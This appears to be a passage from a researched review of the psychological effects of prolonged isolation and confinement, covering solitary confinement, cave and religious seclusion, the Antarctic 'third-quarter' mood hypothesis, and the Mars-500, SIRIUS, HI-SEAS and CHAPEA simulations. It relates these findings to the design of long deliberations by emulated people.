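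Luigi and colleagues set out to exclude studies of prisoners who had volunteered for solitary. That is sensible for a review of punishment, but it removes the comparison that would be most useful for judging whether choice matters. They still included a Canadian study that followed prisoners for 60 days and had both willing and unwilling men in its segregated group. That group had only 23 men, too few to draw any useful conclusions about the difference.

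Giguère and colleagues looked at solitary confinement used as punishment. They cite a Louisiana survey in which prisoners in punitive isolation were about twice as likely to harm themselves as prisoners isolated for administrative or protective reasons. In another study, with only ten men in each group, those in punitive isolation were more distressed than those in administrative isolation. These results hint that the reason for the isolation matters, since the physical conditions were at least broadly similar. But we would also expect these results if prisons punish people who were already struggling.

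Imposed solitary confinement probably makes people's mental health moderately worse on average and severely harms some. It is unclear how much of this harm comes from being alone. Luigi and colleagues suggest that hostile staff may trouble isolated prisoners as much as the lack of company does. Emulated people could deliberate in isolation without guards, so that part of the harm might not apply to them.

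### Caves, retreats and cloisters

Chosen seclusion has produced better stories and thinner data.

| Case | Length | Way out | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michel Siffre, Texas cave, 1972 | About six months | Telephone to a team above | Measured: sleep, body temperature and test performance, for one man |
| Beatriz Flamini, Spanish cave, 2021–23 | 500 days, with one short break | Panic button | Monitored by researchers, but known mainly from her own account |
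| Shamatha Project meditation retreats, from 2007 | Three months | Free to leave | Measured, with a randomly assigned waiting list |
| Hermits and enclosed religious orders | Years to a lifetime | Open before vows, costly after | Almost entirely described |

Siffre, a French geologist, spent two months in an Alpine cave without a clock in 1962, and later did a longer stay in a cave in Texas. He chose the Texas stay, designed the experiment himself and believed in its purpose, yet he became deeply depressed and thought about suicide. One case can't show how people usually respond to chosen confinement, but it does show that choosing confinement isn't always enough to prevent serious distress.

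Flamini, a Spanish mountaineer, came out of her cave in April 2023 believing she had been inside for 160 or 170 days. She had left it once, for about a week in a tent, because of a technical fault. She said she had heard sounds that weren't there, but also that she had been content and had not wanted to come out. Her case is weak evidence that other people with a purpose could manage 500 days alone, because a different volunteer might have pressed the button in the first month, and few people would have heard about it.

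The Shamatha Project, run by researchers at the University of California, Davis, is far better evidence because it had a proper comparison group. The researchers randomly assigned 60 experienced meditators to a three-month retreat or a waiting list. Those on retreat got better at a tedious sustained-attention task and reported improved wellbeing. But they meditated near other people, with a teacher and shared sessions, so the project tested training in a secluded place more than solitude.

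Religious seclusion has lasted longest. The British-born Buddhist nun Tenzin Palmo lived for 12 years in a Himalayan cave, the last three in strict retreat, and described it as a good life. But Evagrius, a monk in the Egyptian desert in the fourth century, described a state called acedia, in which a monk keeps looking out of his cell, feels that the sun has barely moved, and comes to hate the place and his work. Monks who had chosen their cells evidently experienced something like what Heron called the pathology of boredom. Nobody knows how many suffered from it or how many left.

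Monastic founders took selection seriously. Benedict's sixth-century rule made a newcomer wait at the door for several days and then live in the monastery for a year before promising to stay. Senior monks read him the whole rule three times during that year, and he was free to leave after each reading. Benedict also thought monks should become hermits only after long testing in a community.

### What would isolate the effect of choice

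Comparing Tenzin Palmo with prisoners at Pelican Bay doesn't show that choice makes the difference, because the people differed before they were isolated. Cave explorers and experienced meditators have selected themselves for liking solitude, and organisers then screen them. Prisons do nearly the opposite. Giguère and colleagues found that the odds of being sent to punitive isolation were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder as for others, and 1.66 times as high for those with a personality disorder. They also cite an earlier analysis of all forms of solitary confinement that put the figure at 1.62.

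The conditions differ as well. A retreat has a teacher, decent food and a view, while a supermax prisoner may leave his cell only in chains. The freedom to leave also distorts the results, because unhappy volunteers go home and those who remain look well. Luigi and colleagues point out that prison staff may similarly move the worst-affected people out of solitary confinement before researchers count them, which would make solitary look less harmful than it is.

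Fitzalan Howard, in *The effect of segregation*, explains that random assignment makes two groups comparable even in ways nobody can observe, so researchers can be more confident that segregation caused any difference in outcomes. But a prison service that randomly assigned people to segregation would learn what segregation does to prisoners and nothing about the effect of choice, because nobody in either group would have chosen.

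To isolate the effect of choice, researchers would have to keep the seclusion the same and vary how people came to be in it. They could recruit people willing to spend a month either alone in a comfortable building or in an ordinary residence, and ask each of them privately which they would prefer. A coin toss would then decide whether each person got their preference or was assigned by a second toss. Among the people who wanted seclusion and got it, researchers could compare those who were given their choice with those assigned by the second toss, since both groups would have the same tastes and the same rooms. The people who wanted company but were assigned seclusion would show how people experience it when it is unwelcome.

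The effect of being free to leave needs a separate experiment. Half of the volunteers could leave at any time on full pay, and the other half would lose most of their pay if they left early. The researchers would have to keep measuring those who left and count them in their original groups, or the free-exit group would look healthier because its unhappiest members had gone. No ethics committee would let researchers lock volunteers in, so the experiment could test the effect of a financial penalty for leaving but not the effect of being unable to leave.

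Around 1970 the American psychologists David Glass and Jerome Singer exposed volunteers in a laboratory to bursts of loud, unpredictable noise. They gave some of them a switch that would stop the noise, but asked them not to use it unless they had to. Almost none pressed it, yet these volunteers later kept trying longer at insoluble puzzles and made fewer proofreading mistakes than those without a switch. Having a way out may therefore help people even if they never use it. Orne and Scheibe's panic button seems to have had the opposite effect, but it was a warning of danger rather than a means of control.

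### Three hard cases

Members of an Antarctic winter crew have agreed to be there and have a purpose and a fair amount of control, but they can't leave until spring. Nobody has wronged a mechanic who wants to go home in June, since he knew the terms and the weather keeps him there. But his agreement the previous year is weak evidence of how he will feel in June. The French submariners also went willingly, and their positive emotions still declined. If the designers of a deliberation offered no way out, crews like these would be a closer comparison than a retreat or a prison.

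The second case is an emulation whose original signed the consent form before the scan. The emulated person remembers signing it, and so may feel bound by it as by any other promise. But the original agreed to a century that somebody else will live through, and people commit other people's time more readily than their own. The obvious remedy is to ask for the emulated person's consent on waking, before the long run begins, and again at intervals.

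Asking an emulated person to consent to confinement is worthwhile only if they have a tolerable alternative. If the alternative to deliberating is being switched off, they have less of a choice than a prisoner who asks for protective custody. Designers could also restart the same scan, put the question differently each time and keep the first copy that said yes, which no prison or monastery has been able to do. The recorded consent would then be a product of the designers' persistence. A rule that the first refusal is final for every copy would prevent this, but a refusal made on one bad morning would then bind them all.

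Asking deliberators again later whether they want to stay is not fully reliable, because confinement can change what people want. Haney describes prisoners who at first craved company and later feared it, and others who had adapted so thoroughly that they might be unable to live anywhere else. A deliberator who says after forty years that they would like to stay may be content, or may have lost the ability to want anything else. Both outsiders and the deliberator would find it hard to tell which.

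Suppose a deliberator has consent, control, a purpose they endorse and an unlocked door, but believes that if they leave, the deliberation will fail and humanity will suffer for it. No designer has coerced them, but their own purpose keeps them from leaving. Similarly, Haney notes that men held in supermax prisons as gang members could often get out only by informing on others. A man who refused out of loyalty was in one sense free to leave, but nobody would expect that freedom to have protected his mind.

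Conscientious people are the most likely to stay however much it harms them, and they are also the people designers would most want to recruit. A right to leave would therefore least protect the people on whom the result most depended. They might stay while exhausted or depressed, and their judgement would still go into the conclusions. The right would protect them only if they also had good reason to believe that the work could continue without them.

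## Mood over time and the third-quarter hypothesis

Conscientious people might go on deliberating while depressed, so designers would want to know when depression is most likely. The best-known prediction, the third-quarter phenomenon, is that mood and morale are worst in the third quarter of a stay, whatever its length. Psychologists have tested it for more than thirty years, mostly in Antarctica, and have found little support for the strict version. But some of the tests found a loss of positive feeling without much distress, which may matter more for a deliberation.

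### What Bechtel and Berning proposed

The third-quarter hypothesis began with anecdotes from a 1970s study of life in cold regions. Chaplains, teachers, police officers and base commanders told the researchers that the hardest part of the winter was February, after the worst of the cold had passed. The chaplains said marriage counselling peaked then, the police remembered more accidents and assaults, and the commanders thought more people were absent. The study's final report left these stories out for lack of hard data. Bechtel and Berning (1991) revived them in *The Third-Quarter Phenomenon* and suggested that they reflected something common to stressful periods with a fixed end.

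Their hypothesis concerns the fraction of the stay that a person has completed, not the time that has passed. If a stay lasts $T$ and someone has been there for a time $t$, the low should fall where

$$0.5 < \frac{t}{T} < 0.75$$

In a 12-month stay, that means months 7 to 9. In a 520-day simulated mission it means days 260 to 390, and in a deliberation of 100 years it means years 50 to 75. (The definition is slightly loose. Bechtel and Berning put the centre of the bad period near the two-thirds mark, but the middle of the third quarter is at five-eighths. Over a century the two are about four years apart.)

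*Third quarter phenomenon* (Smith and Sandal, 2017) gives the usual explanation, that people know the first half is over and expect an equally long period still to come. This only works if they know when the stay will end. If a stay has no known end, $T$ has no value and the hypothesis makes no prediction. Leake's plan would be such a case, because the simulated people have all the time they need. It's also unclear what counts as one stay. Deliberators who divided a century into one-year terms might have a bad quarter-century, a bad three months every year, or both.

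### Other causes of a bad winter

The hypothesis is hard to test in Antarctica because several other causes would produce much the same mood curve there. A crew that stays from February to November reaches its third quarter between July and mid-September, during or just after the darkest part of the year. Darkness disturbs sleep and can lower mood. Long exposure to cold changes how the body handles thyroid hormones, which may also lower mood. Kanas, Gushin and Yusupova (2021) point out in *Whither the Third Quarter Phenomenon?* that crews also can't go outside for recreation during the third quarter.

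Alternatively, mood might decline steadily as people run out of patience, then lift when they can look forward to going home. If the relief began three months before departure, the low in a 12-month stay would come at the end of month nine, just inside the third quarter. In a 100-year stay it would come after 99 years and nine months.

| Account | When mood is lowest | If the stay is twice as long | In a sealed building with ordinary lighting |
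|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter | Between 50 and 75 percent of the way through | Twice as late | Unchanged |
| Midwinter darkness | In or soon after the darkest months | Same months, once every winter | No low |
| Steady decline | On the last day | Later, and probably lower | Unchanged |
| Decline, then relief | Shortly before the end | Still shortly before the end | Unchanged |

Researchers can therefore compare stations at different latitudes in the same winter, since the crews share a calendar but get different amounts of daylight. They can also compare stays of different lengths, or study people in sealed chambers without seasons. An unexpected extension would be an even sharper test, because the low in mood should move once people learn the new end date.

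Frequent measurements can also show the shape of the change over time. The review *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)* describes a study of 63 people who wintered at the German Neumayer station. Their sleep time fell linearly through the year, while their time in bed rose to a peak in midwinter and then fell. The first pattern looks like a cumulative effect and the second like a seasonal one, and three measurements a year would hardly have separated them.

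### Three stations in one winter

Palinkas and Houseal (2000), in *Stages of Change in Mood and Behavior During a Winter in Antarctica*, came close to making the latitude comparison. They followed 87 American men and women who spent the winter of 1991 at the South Pole, at McMurdo on the coast, or at Palmer, which is far enough north for the sun to rise every day. The Palmer crew's mood didn't change significantly between May and October. If the third quarter of a stay were enough to lower mood, it should have done so there too. But a modest dip could go undetected in a small crew, and the reported data for Palmer start two months later than those for the other stations.

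At the South Pole, the crew became less tense, depressed, angry, confused and tired from March to August, when the sun was down. Between August and October, as the sun returned, tension and fatigue rose and vigour fell. This pattern doesn't fit a simple effect of darkness. It doesn't fit the third-quarter hypothesis well either, because the third quarter at the Pole is roughly July and August, counting from the last flight out in February. Those two months look more like the February of the chaplains' stories, when the worst was already over. The crew may also have had more to do between August and October, with summer staff on the way.

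The choice of questionnaire seems to matter too. In *Behavior and Performance on Long-Duration Spaceflights*, Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues describe another study from the same three stations and the same winter, presumably with mostly the same people. Mild cases on a scale for seasonal depression became more common between late summer and midwinter. The South Pole crew could therefore look better on one measure and worse on another in the same months.

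Palinkas and colleagues also combined monthly mood scores from 83 people who wintered at the South Pole between 1991 and 1994. Mood was worse from July to October than from March to June, and a model with this split explained about 68 percent of the variation ($r^2 = 0.677$). They took this as a sign of a third-quarter phenomenon, caused by people realising that half the stay was still to come. But mood stayed equally bad through the fourth quarter, so the data support a worse second half rather than a third-quarter low. The 1991 crew's mood improved until August, which suggests large differences between years that the combined figures don't show.

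Other Antarctic results are mixed. Steel (2001), in *Polar Moods*, found moderate support for a third-quarter drop in two studies at one remote base, with stronger support on some dimensions of mood than others. But in the first study people rated all twelve months from memory, and someone who remembers a winter as a story may give it a low point near the end. *Circadian Levels of Serum Melatonin and Cortisol*, a study of a year's residence in Antarctica, found more depression and anxiety in midwinter than in summer. *Modulations of Neuroendocrine Stress Responses During Confinement in Antarctica* compared two stations and found no significant change in anxiety between February, July and November at either, though the average was slightly lower in July at both. Wilson (2011), in *The third-quarter phenomenon in Antarctic personnel*, reviewed the earlier literature and loosened the hypothesis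 to say that discomfort often comes in the second half, usually in the third quarter but sometimes lasting into the fourth. This version fits the data better but is harder to distinguish from steady decline.

### Away from the polar night

The claim that mood depends on the fraction of the stay completed needs support from stays of very different lengths, and a little exists. *A Critical Period of Adaptation* (Zhu 2017), a short review in a minor journal, cites a master's thesis on 75 Chinese oil workers who spent 28 days at a time offshore. Their negative mood peaked around days 19 and 20, within the third quarter. Polar winter can't explain that peak, but fatigue followed by relief in the last week could. The same review describes six divers who spent 32 days in a pressure chamber. Their hostility peaked in the third quarter, but it also changed sharply at many other points.

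Longer studies have mostly found no third-quarter effect. Wang and Wu (2015) saw none in a crew who filled in weekly mood questionnaires during 80 days in a sealed mock space station in Beijing. Kanas and colleagues report that 30 astronauts and cosmonauts on missions of four to seven months showed no significant change in mood between any quarters. This result is from Kanas's own earlier research, though that research used stricter statistics than most. They also say that several studies of the 520-day Mars-500 simulation found little evidence of the effect, and that the reports of third-quarter trouble in Biosphere 2, a sealed greenhouse in Arizona, are anecdotal.

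The best evidence from space for the third-quarter hypothesis is Jack Stuster's analysis of the private journals of 20 astronauts, which Kanas and colleagues also describe. He subtracted the share of negative entries from the share of positive ones and plotted the difference for each quarter. The difference declined in the third quarter in 14 of the 20 journals, and in 17 for entries about personal adjustment. Stuster judged the plots by eye and reported no statistical tests. If each astronaut had an even chance of a decline, the chance of 14 or more declines would be about 6 percent, and of 17 or more about 0.1 percent. The adjustment result is therefore probably not luck, even allowing for the several categories he examined. But a steady decline throughout the mission would also produce a decline in the third quarter, so these counts can't show that the third quarter is special.

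Zhu suggests that the effect appears only when a mission is monotonous, which would explain why astronauts, who have busy and varied schedules, seem to avoid it. This is plausible, and it implies that a deliberation with one task and the same company throughout could be prone to the effect. But the explanation is post hoc, and none of these studies varied monotony to test it.

Bechtel and Berning themselves warned that publicity could create the effect. A volunteer who knows the length of the mission and has heard of the third-quarter phenomenon may produce the slump because the experimenter expects it. Orne raised the same worry, about what he called demand characteristics, for experiments that lasted hours rather than months.

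### Combining the studies

Hawkes and Norris (2017), in *Time-dependent mood fluctuations in Antarctic personnel*, carried out the largest test so far, a meta-analysis of 21 studies with 1,826 participants. (In the thesis behind the article, Hawkes (2016) counted 20 studies and 1,817 participants.) They analysed negative mood in three ways:

- Month by month, using studies with repeated measurements during a stay. Negative mood did not peak in August or September, where they placed the third-quarter point.
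- Before and after summer stays. Negative mood was higher at the baseline measurement than at the end.
- Before and after winter stays. Negative mood was again higher at the baseline.

Only the monthly analysis tests the hypothesis, because a comparison of two dates can't reveal a low point between them. Its result is strong evidence against a general third-quarter peak at that time of year, but weaker evidence against the hypothesis as Bechtel and Berning stated it, because the third quarter falls in different months for different people. For example, someone who arrives in November for a one-year stay reaches it in May.

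The before-and-after results count against steady decline, at least for negative mood. They don't show that Antarctica is good for people, because preparing to leave home is stressful and people tend to report more symptoms the first time they fill in a questionnaire than on later occasions. (This tendency may also explain part of the early improvement in all five groups of Colorado prisoners.) Palinkas and colleagues found the opposite trend in 657 men who wintered between 1963 and 1974. Their average score on a ten-item scale covering symptoms such as loneliness, irritability and poor sleep rose from 7.2 early in the winter to 9.1 late in it, a little under half a standard deviation. Both results could be right if people are anxious before they leave, feel better once they have settled in, and then slowly get worse. In Hawkes's thesis, the direction of the before-and-after difference varied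 with the crews' cultural orientation, which makes a single average less useful.

Candice Alfano and colleagues reviewed the wider literature in 2018, including spaceflight, polar expeditions and simulations of more than 100 days. According to Kanas and colleagues, 13 of the 26 reports in that review suggested no change in negative emotions over time, while the others found increases or decreases. Alfano's group concluded that the evidence for a third-quarter effect came mainly from anecdotes and broad measures of functioning. A study of a dozen people will often miss a real change, so the 13 reports of no change don't establish that mood is stable. Still, if the third-quarter low were as regular as the hypothesis says, the other 13 should have agreed on a direction.

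### Three winters at Concordia

Some crews' moods worsen in midwinter. In *Effects of a long-term isolated, confined and extreme environment in Antarctica*, de Sequeira, Bruguera and colleagues (2026) followed 36 people through three winters at Concordia, a French-Italian station high on the ice sheet. Participants rated their feelings monthly on ten sliding scales and a checklist of positive and negative emotions, and filled in a longer mood questionnaire every three months. The station doctor also rated each crew member monthly on the same ten scales.

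Wellbeing dropped markedly in midwinter and partly recovered towards the end of the stay. Positive emotion fell, fatigue, confusion and tension rose, and homesickness peaked in the middle of winter. Because the darkest months at Concordia overlap with the third quarter, we can't tell from this study whether the darkness or the stage of the mission caused the drop. The comparison between crews is more useful, since the three groups' moods followed distinct courses even though they lived in the same building under the same conditions. De Sequeira and colleagues attribute this to differences in the groups themselves. With three crews, that is only a reasonable guess, but the variation is a reason to doubt that any single curve fits everyone, including emulated people.

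The doctors generally rated crew members as happier than they rated themselves, especially in one of the three winters. Each doctor was part of the crew and lived through the same winter, so the doctors' standards may have shifted along with everyone else's. A deliberating group that relied on one of its own members to notice trouble would have the same problem.

### Psychological hibernation

Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, studied 27 people in two other Concordia crews. Besides mood and sleep, they measured how often people used four ways of coping with problems: tackling them directly, seeking distraction or relaxation, avoiding them, and comforting themselves by thinking, for example, that worse things happen. They expected people in midwinter to feel worse, to avoid problems more often, and to use direct action and comforting thoughts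 less often.

People used all four coping strategies less in midwinter, including avoidance. Positive emotion also dipped, but negative emotion stayed low throughout. The effect sizes for a dip-shaped curve were between 0.70 and 0.82 for the coping scales, 0.43 for positive emotion and a negligible 0.07 for negative emotion. The "hibernation" was therefore a loss of enthusiasm and effort rather than a drop in distress.

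Sandal and colleagues suggest that people cope with prolonged stress by disengaging mentally. The University of Manchester's press release, *Antarctic researchers enter a state of 'psychological hibernation', study finds*, explains that it makes sense to save your energy if conditions are beyond your control but you know they will improve. The drawback is that you may react slowly when something changes.

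There are more ordinary explanations. The crews may have been reluctant to admit distress, as Sandal and colleagues acknowledge, though this wouldn't explain why coping changed with the season. Perhaps fewer problems came up in midwinter, so people had less to cope with. Or they may have tired of answering the same 47 questions about coping every month. Boredom wouldn't explain a recovery in spring, but active problem solving hardly recovered. Its correlation with time over the last five months was only 0.04, compared with 0.39 for comforting thoughts. The linear decline in problem solving over the whole stay was also nearly as strong as the dip. For a group whose job is to solve problems, this decline may be the most worrying result in the study, although a sample of 27 people is too small to support a firm conclusion.

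The pattern also appears outside Concordia. The French submariners described earlier showed much the same change without a polar winter, though they too had no daylight. Earlier researchers in Antarctica described an "Antarctic stare", a state of drifting attention and absent-mindedness that Sandal and colleagues place around the third quarter.

### Why flatness might matter more than sadness

Sad people usually know that something is wrong. They complain, ask for help or try to leave, and others can take their mood into account. People whose emotions have flattened may truthfully report that they are not unhappy, so monitoring Sandal's crews only for distress would have turned up nothing worrying.

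Flatness also affects the motivation that deliberation needs. The positive emotion scale in both Concordia studies measures how interested, alert, attentive, determined and inspired people feel. These are roughly the feelings that make someone pursue a hard question when nobody is forcing them to. A group low in them might stop raising objections and accept the first answer that everyone can live with. An outside observer could easily mistake this for agreement after careful thought.

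Fading enthusiasm poses a further risk when people deliberate about values. People judge how good a possible future would be partly by imagining it and noticing how they feel. Someone whose enthusiasm has faded may give too little weight to joy, adventure or love, and conclude that a safe and uneventful world is good enough, which would be a case of value drift. Sadness can also bias judgement, but a sad person still feels that some things would be much better than others.

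There is a reasonable case that this flatness wouldn't harm deliberation. Calm people may reason more fairly than excited ones, and many contemplatives spend years trying to loosen the hold of their feelings. The changes at Concordia were also modest, and neither study tested whether they affected anyone's judgement. Sandal and colleagues note that detachment is also a symptom of burnout, but they lean towards seeing hibernation as a healthy adaptation, partly because it lifts when conditions improve. At Concordia, the sun and then the planes return on dates everyone knows in advance. Emulated deliberators would have no such change in conditions unless the designers arranged one, and a ten-month winter can't show whether the flatness would lift without it.

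## The 520-day Mars-500 simulation and later simulated missions

The Mars-500 simulation kept six men in a sealed building without seasons for 17 months, so a polar winter can't have caused what happened to them. The men reacted very differently to the same conditions, and this variation is more useful than any average.

### The facility and the crew

The Institute of Biomedical Problems in Moscow ran the simulation with six men from 3 June 2010 to 4 November 2011. Russia chose three of them, the European Space Agency two and China one. They were between 27 and 38 years old and had trained together. They lived in connected modules totalling 550 cubic metres, about the volume of a large house, with limited food and water and no daylight. They exercised and worked five days a week on maintenance and experiments.

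From day 54 to day 470, messages to and from mission control arrived late, as they would on a real flight. Halfway through, the crew spent a month in simulated Mars orbit, during which three of the men went out onto a mock Martian surface. Scientists ran 91 experiments over the mission, including questionnaires about the men's values. The men were paid volunteers who could leave at any time, though none did.

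### Movement and sleep

Each man wore a wrist monitor that recorded movement and light every minute. Basner, Dinges and colleagues (2013), in *Mars 520-d mission simulation reveals protracted crew hypokinesis and alterations of sleep*, used the recordings to divide the men's time into activity, waking rest and sleep. Between the first and last quarters of the mission, the average day changed in three ways:

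- Active time fell by 1.12 hours, or 7 percent.
- Sleep rose by 0.59 hours, from 7.12 to 7.71 hours.
- Waking rest rose by 0.54 hours, or 50 percent.

The men's activity dropped steeply in the first three months and then slowly for another 13 months. The light they were exposed to while active also fell by about a quarter, from 105 to 78 lux. Basner and colleagues compared the overall pattern to torpor.

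A less worrying explanation is that the men had been too busy to sleep enough at the start. They slept less than 6.8 hours a night in the first 40 days, and they rated their workload highest in the first quarter. The extra sleep probably helped, since their reactions became faster and they had fewer lapses of attention in the second half. But sleep kept increasing from the second quarter to the fourth, when the workload ratings were steady, so a lighter workload can't explain the whole increase.

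In the last 20 days, the men suddenly became more active and slept less, although neither their schedule nor their own ratings showed an increase in workload. The mission managers thought the men were looking forward to getting out. If so, some of the sluggishness lifted because the end was near. But according to *Sleep in Isolated, Confined, and Extreme (ICE)*, laboratory recordings showed that the men took longer to fall asleep once the confinement began, and that this continued after it ended.

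### Six different reactions

In *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014), much the same team reported the results of weekly questionnaires and a three-minute reaction test that each man took twice a week. The team labelled the men a to f at random to protect their privacy.

| Man | Sleep | Mood and stress | Other results |
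|---|---|---|---|
| a | Slept at night and took daytime naps, which grew longer | Reported no depressive symptoms | No crewmate named him as a frequent contact |
| b | Lived on a cycle of almost 25 hours | Reported no depressive symptoms | Often asleep while the others were awake |
| c | Normal | Reported no depressive symptoms, but often felt tired | One of the two men the others talked to most |
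| d | Normal, 7.8 hours a day | Among the least stressed and tired | The most active, and the other frequent contact |
| e | Normal timing | Reported depressive symptoms in 93 percent of weeks | Reported 51 percent of all conflicts |
| f | 6.5 hours a day, with worsening insomnia | The most stressed | Reported 34 percent of all conflicts and had 64 percent of the attention lapses |

Because of his cycle, crewman b lived through about 500 "days" in the 520 calendar days, though he still came to breakfast every morning. For about 2,500 hours, a fifth of the mission, either a or b was asleep while the others were awake, or awake while the others were asleep.

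Man e's depression was usually below the clinical threshold. His score indicated mild depression in seven of the 74 weeks and moderate depression in one. The team had removed the question about suicidal thoughts for cultural reasons, so his scores on the full questionnaire could have been higher.

Basner and colleagues concluded that only crew members c and d had no disturbance, but that depends on what counts as a disturbance. Afternoon napping is minor, so a could reasonably join the healthy group, while c's tiredness might be a reason to exclude him. If only distress and poor alertness count, two of the six had real trouble.

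The men reported 41 conflicts with mission control and eight with one another. Each man could report at most one of each kind a week, so about 9 percent of the weekly reports included a conflict with mission control and about 2 percent included one with a crewmate. Mission control gave the orders and its replies came late, so the men had plenty to argue with it about. Some of the conflict may have been tension within the crew that the men redirected at mission control, and it is also easier to report a conflict with people you don't live with.

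The alertness results are reassuring for every crew member except f. But this team's only performance test measured how quickly the men responded when a counter appeared on a screen. A crew could keep its reaction times and still become worse at weighing an argument, which this test wouldn't detect.

### Why an average over six people says little

The crew's average depression score was very low, at 2.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nearly all of it came from crewmember e, and three of the men never ticked a single item, so the average describes neither e nor the others. The slight rise in depression and distress during the second half of the mission also came largely from e.

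Basner and colleagues measured how much of the variation came from lasting differences between the men, using the intraclass correlation:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between men}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between men}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within men}}}$$

$\rho$ is the share of the variation in a measure that comes from lasting differences between the men rather than from changes week to week. It averaged 0.55 across the self-report measures and was 0.79 for mental fatigue.

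This matters for how much the study can tell us about people in general. The crew filled in 444 depression questionnaires, but 74 answers from one man are not like answers from 74 men. A standard correction converts $m$ reports from each of $n$ people into an equivalent number of independent reports:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With six men, 74 weeks and $\rho = 0.55$, the formula gives about 11. A century-long mission would hardly have raised this, because the formula approaches $n/\rho$, also about 11, as $m$ grows. Studying the same people for longer therefore provides more information about them but almost none about anyone else.

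The proportions are just as uncertain. One of the six crewmen had persistent depressive symptoms, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from under 1 percent to 64 percent. Even that interval is valid only if the crew was a random sample, and it wasn't, because three space agencies had each screened their own candidates.

Anyone who ran a few selected minds for a long time would have the same problem, because the outcome would depend heavily on who they were. Running a thousand copies of one person wouldn't solve it, since copies of e might all become depressed. Adding different people makes the outcome depend less on any one of them, but it also makes some trouble almost inevitable. If each person independently had a one-in-six chance of lasting distress, a group of six would have a 67 percent chance of including at least one distressed member, and a town of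 30 would have a chance above 99 percent. The designers would therefore need a group that could still think well with several unhappy members.

Basner and colleagues are more hopeful about selection. Most of the differences between crew members appeared early and lasted, so a much shorter trial might identify vulnerable people. Designers could give emulated candidates a trial of a few subjective months and choose those who coped. This seems worth doing, but f's insomnia got worse as the mission went on, so a short trial would have underestimated it. Nobody knows, either, whether a man who is fine for 17 months will be fine in year 40.

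Selection by questionnaire could also exclude candid people, and people deliberating about values badly need candour. Before the mission, the men took a test of how far they tended to present themselves in a favourable light. Man e scored lowest, while a and f were among those who scored much higher. Some of the others may have had symptoms that they didn't report. A selection committee relying on questionnaires would have rejected e, who was perhaps the most candid man in the crew.

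### Which findings recurred

Three later programmes have kept crews in isolation for four months to about a year. The Hawaii Space Exploration Analog and Simulation (HI-SEAS) used a dome on the volcano Mauna Loa. SIRIUS used the Mars-500 chambers in Moscow. NASA's Crew Health and Performance Exploration Analog (CHAPEA) uses a 3D-printed habitat in Houston.

| Mission | Dates | Crew | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
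| HI-SEAS, missions 3 to 5 | 2014–17 | Six each, men and women | 8, 12 and 8 months |
| SIRIUS-19 | 2019 | Three men, three women | 120 days |
| SIRIUS-21 | 2021–22 | Six, then five | 254 days |
| SIRIUS-23 | 2023–24 | Two men, four women | 366 days |
| CHAPEA 1 | 2023–24 | Four | 378 days |
| CHAPEA 2 | 2025–26 | Four | 378 days |

The Mars-500 finding that later simulations repeated most clearly is what Russian psychologists call "detachment". As Mars-500 went on, the crew told mission control less about their problems and made more decisions on their own. Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021), in *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, found the same in SIRIUS-19. The crew could telephone mission control without delay only in the first and last ten days. They made 320 calls totalling 11 hours in the first ten days and 34 calls totalling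 77 minutes in the last ten. Their video messages also became fewer and mentioned fewer problems and requests. As in Mars-500, contact increased temporarily around the simulated landing.

Much of this is probably competence, because people who have learned to run the equipment don't need to ask about it. Supolkina and colleagues partly accept that explanation, but they also report that the silence in Mars-500 sometimes kept mission control from understanding the situation on board. People overseeing a deliberation could also hear less and less from the group, and they couldn't easily tell whether it had problems it wasn't reporting.

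Individual differences appeared again in SIRIUS-19. Software that analysed faces in the crew's video messages detected more fear and less joy in one person as the mission went on, and the reverse in another. Three of the others became less expressive overall.

The evidence on sleep is thinner. Glos, Salanitro and colleagues (2026), in *Sleep structure and autonomic nervous system state during four months of isolation*, recorded the SIRIUS-19 crew on three undisturbed nights in isolation. The crew averaged just over seven hours of sleep on days 5 and 71, but only six on day 117, three days before the end. That would fit the restlessness of the last weeks of Mars-500, though a difference on a single night with six people could easily be chance. The recordings don't show the long, slow increase in sleep, but three nights could hardly reveal it.

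The studies differ on how mood and stress change over time. Basner and colleagues found no third-quarter effect on any measure in Mars-500. Dunn Rosenberg, Jannasch and colleagues (2022), in *Biobehavioral and psychosocial stress changes during three 8–12 month spaceflight analog missions*, combined questionnaires, sleep records and hormone measurements from the 18 people in the three HI-SEAS crews. They concluded that difficulties were most likely after the halfway point and that ups and downs then continued until the end, without the final recovery that the third-quarter hypothesis predicts. Dopamine and serotonin levels in urine also fell, but this is weak evidence about mood because most of the dopamine and serotonin in urine comes from organs other than the brain. They derived their four-stage model from these three crews, so it needs testing on new ones.

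SIRIUS-23 and the CHAPEA missions could eventually provide better evidence about a full year of confinement. Stepanova's *A year in isolation* reports that SIRIUS-23 included 52 experiments, with journal papers expected by the end of 2025, while Interfax's *Russian-Belarusian crew spends year in isolation to simulate long-term mission to Moon* reports more than 70. Neither account gives psychological results.

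The second CHAPEA crew left its habitat on 31 October 2026. NASA's *CHAPEA Mission 2 Crew Reflects After 378 Days on Simulated Mars* describes a year without windows, with messages taking up to 22 minutes each way. The crew's impressions are positive. Ellen Ellis, the medical officer, said that on most days she didn't feel isolated, because she had three teammates to rely on. But NASA had not yet interpreted the data, and people who have just been applauded for finishing a mission are not the best judges of what it was like.

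CHAPEA comes closest to testing what it would be like to live at high speed. Messages to and from its crew took 44 minutes for a round trip. An emulated person running 1,000 times faster than normal would wait about that long for a friend outside who answered within three seconds. The crew also went two weeks without contact, according to Texas Public Radio's *They spent more than a year inside a NASA hangar in Houston* (2026). At the same speed, the emulated person would wait that long if the friend took 20 minutes to answer. The flight engineer still received more than 4,000 emails, over ten a day, so the crew weren't completely cut off from their families, although they couldn't converse with them in real time.

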